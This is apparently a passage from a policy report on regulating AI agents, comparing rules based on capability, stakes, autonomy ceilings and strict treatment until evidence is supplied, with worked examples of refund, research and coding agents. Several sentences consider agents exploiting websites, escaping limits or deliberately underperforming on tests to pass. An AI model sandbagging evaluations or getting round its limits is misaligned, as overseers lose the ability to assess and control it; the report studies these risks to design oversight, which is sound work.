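Capability can also limit how much freedom an agent gets. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates each agent twice. The capability rating runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The rating for allowed autonomy has five matching levels:

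| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
| A2 | Give advice, while people take all the actions |
| A3 | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| A5 | Run operations within policies that people set in advance |

An agent rated C4 can have at most A4. Reviewers ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, who is accountable and whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions. If the risk is too high, they move down a level and ask again. An agent that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

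One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in live data from drilling sensors. It can break a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and coordinate several smaller agents, so it is rated C4. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems depend on. A person approves consequential repairs and can reverse them. A second agent helps engineers interpret around 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice, at A2, because a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

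The company can later give either agent more freedom, up to that agent's ceiling, without reassessing the agent's capability. These cases show how the method works but provide little evidence that it prevents accidents, because Zheng and colleagues do not compare the agents with similar ones under another rule.

When a higher capability rating raises the ceiling on an agent's autonomy, companies gain by exaggerating capability, whereas they usually gain by understating it. The ratings describe broad skills such as planning and using tools, so they are easy to assign and go out of date slowly, but they don't measure whether an agent can break out of its limits.

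### Strict treatment until the evidence is in

A regulator could also apply strict rules to every agent until its company provides evidence that lighter ones are enough. The scheme for banks by Hsu and colleagues classes an agent as "unprofiled" if the bank has not specified which actions the agent may take, what contains it or what happens when it cannot continue. The bank must then fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk. An agent is also unprofiled if the bank's claims about it lack evidence, so a company gains nothing by withholding information.

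The evidence can have three levels. At the first, the bank compiles its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. At the second, the bank tests the agent where it actually runs. At the third, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests. The agent's overall level is that of its weakest part, so thorough tests of its payment limits can't make up for an untested approval process.

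Strict treatment need not be permanent. Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 supports relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out conditions for promoting an agent, applied separately to each skill. The agent must need fewer corrections than it did three review periods earlier, its correction rate must be below a fixed limit, and a person must authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) proposes similar rules for coding agents, which can be demoted if a model upgrade makes their results worse.

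The review formula can be used to estimate how long an agent's error-free record must be before review can stop. If an agent makes no errors in n similar actions, its true error rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. Reviewing a refund of 2,000 euros is worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 0.3%, so the refund agent would need roughly 960 correct refunds in a row. A retailer with 300 large claims a day would process that many within four days. At the assumed error rate of 1%, the agent would probably make about ten mistakes in that time and stay under review.

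The coding agent's break-even error rate is 0.05%, and demonstrating it takes 6,000 changes without an error. At ten changes a day that would take 600 days, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. An agent can realistically earn trust for frequent actions with modest stakes, but hardly ever for rare and dangerous ones.

### The three agents under each rule

The next table assumes that everyone measures capability and stakes correctly:

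| Rule | Refund agent | Research assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |
| Stakes only | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Heavier duties |
| Baseline plus stakes | Basic log; approval and reasons for large refunds | Basic log | Basic log; approval and reasons for production changes |
| Heavier of two tiers | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |
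| Capability as a ceiling | Supervision; approval for large refunds | Works alone | Approval for production changes |
| Strict until proven | Approval for every refund, later perhaps only for large ones | Stored copies of web pages, later perhaps live ones | Approval for production changes, probably for good |

The refund agent follows a set task with a few tools, which roughly matches C3 and allows at most A3. Actions at A3 need approval unless somebody can reverse them or another safeguard limits the damage. The retailer could argue that a refund of 50 euros meets one of these exceptions, but could hardly argue the same for one of 2,000.

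Under the formula, people should review large refunds and production changes but not web summaries. The baseline-plus-stakes rule and the capability-ceiling rule both give that result. The heavier-tier rule also covers the two dangerous agents, but it would waste much effort if its heavier duties included approving every summary the research assistant writes.

### When a measurement is wrong

Suppose the research assistant scores below the capability threshold because it was tested with a small token budget, although it could exploit a badly built website. If one task in 10,000 caused 100,000 euros of damage this way, the expected loss per task would rise by 10 euros, ten times the loss from ordinary mistakes. Reading the finished summary would prevent none of this damage. Limiting the assistant to stored copies of web pages might prevent 95% of it, and would be worthwhile if the restriction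 cost less than 9.50 euros per task.

Suppose also that the retailer reports a refund limit of 50 euros per payment, but the agent can make repeated payments on an order, up to a total of 2,000 euros. Based on the reported limit, a check seems to save 40 cents instead of 16 euros.

| Rule | Research assistant's capability underestimated | Refund agent's stakes understated |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | Missed | Makes no difference; the agent already had lighter duties |
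| Stakes only | Makes no difference; the rule ignores capability | Missed |
| Baseline plus stakes | Found afterwards, if someone checks the logged web requests | Found afterwards, if someone adds up the payments on each order |
| Heavier of two tiers | Missed, because the stakes also look low | Missed, because capability is also low |
| Capability as a ceiling | The agent may get less autonomy, but nobody tests its limits | Partly covered, because supervision continues |
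| Strict until proven | Found in advance, if the tests probe the agent's limits | Found in advance, if someone tests for repeated payments |

The heavier-tier rule protects surprisingly poorly against measurement errors. It makes up for a wrongly low score on one measure only when the other measure is high, and only the coding agent is high on both. If each measure wrongly came out low 20% of the time, independently of the other, the coding agent would miss the heavier duties 4% of the time. The research assistant and the refund agent would each miss them 20% of the time, the same rate as under the single trigger that covers them.

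A capability ceiling handles underestimates better because a low rating can only reduce the agent's freedom, so a model would gain no autonomy by deliberately underperforming on tests. But more supervision of the research assistant's summaries would not reveal what it does to websites while producing them.

Strict initial treatment is the only design here that could find both errors before any harm occurs, but its success depends on the quality of the evidence. Even the first level of Hsu and colleagues' scheme compares a company's policies with its settings, so it would record a conflict if, for example, the policy allowed an agent only to read data but the agent's credentials also let it write. For the refund agent, a tester could attempt a second payment on the same order. The research assistant is harder to test because a model that holds back during the test could still pass. Only the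 basic log could then reveal the problem, so it makes sense to require the log even for agents that have passed every test.

### Double burdens and complexity

Measuring both capability and stakes could mean paying for two sets of assessments. The developer of a frontier model tests it for hacking ability, a software company assesses the coding agent it builds on the model, and each customer may want its own assessment. Companies can avoid much of this by answering for the parts they control and reusing existing assessments of the rest. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a bank's internal platform for building agents should have its own profile, whose limits every agent on the platform inherits. The bank then needs to pay only once to have those limits independently verified. But one breach of the platform's limits voids every profile that depends on them.

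Some of the burden comes from duties that do not match the danger an agent poses. The research assistant's capability is a reason to test whether it can get around its limits, but not to have someone approve its summaries. The refund agent's stakes are a reason to require approvals and written justification, but not expensive tests of its hacking ability. A combined rule could use capability to decide how thoroughly a company must test an agent's limits, and stakes to decide who must approve and explain its actions. The coding agent, the only one of the three that needs both sets of duties, would have both.

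Liu and colleagues give different reasons for their own strict rule. They argue that no number of harmless properties should offset a dangerous one, and that early warnings help innovation in the long run by leading developers to build better safeguards. The first argument is sound, but they offer no evidence for the second. They also mention that Britain's National Health Service adopted speech technology despite its high-risk features, and that the technology has made clinical work much more efficient. A top tier with slow approval could delay such tools.

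Complexity is harder to avoid. Hsu and colleagues' scheme has five levels of autonomy, twelve classes of action, 52 candidate uses and 55 controls. The first test they propose is whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. Zheng and colleagues kept to five levels on each scale so that lawyers and risk staff could use them too. For most agents, a regulator could start by establishing only the maximum damage the agent's permissions allow and whether anyone has tested that the limits hold. The longer lists are useful mainly when the damage could be serious.

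### Small firms

Assessments cost the most per action for companies whose agents take few actions. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a study by Frey and Presidente which found that the EU's data protection law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and hurt smaller firms disproportionately. Rules for agents could easily have the same effect. If a full assessment cost 20,000 euros, then over a year it would add about half a cent per claim for the retailer with 10,000 claims a day, but 10 euros per claim for a shop with 2,000 claims a year.

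Instead of buying the assessment, the shop could keep approving every refund, which would cost half as much, or 10,000 euros a year at 5 euros a check. It could also lower the agent's limit until a mistake would do little harm. Strict treatment by default is therefore less of a threat to small firms than it sounds, because they handle few enough actions for people to review. It is hardest on small firms with many high-stakes actions, but their customers need protection as much as other firms' customers do.

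### Good records from easy work

An agent can earn a good record by doing easy work. The refund agent might handle 10,000 claims for phone cases correctly and then receive many fraudulent laptop claims after Christmas. Its record, though accurate, would provide little evidence of how well it would handle the laptop claims.

Weber and Taneja saw a mild version of this in a small pilot that used a language model to score an agent's professional advice. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when requests moved to an unfamiliar topic, and the score for giving clear, realistic next steps fell to 0.770. A different way of generating answers brought the average back to 0.957. The pilot used only 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison and had no significance tests, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it usually is.

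Careless reviewers can also inflate an agent's record, so Weber and Taneja recommend checking their attention with planted errors.

A rule can keep easy work from earning too much trust by counting an agent's record only towards similar work. A record with 50-euro refunds should count only towards refunds of about that size, and a record with honest customers should not count as evidence of how the agent handles fraud. The retailer should add difficult and fraudulent claims to the test before raising the agent's limit. It should also bring back approvals automatically when the mix of claims changes, without waiting for losses.
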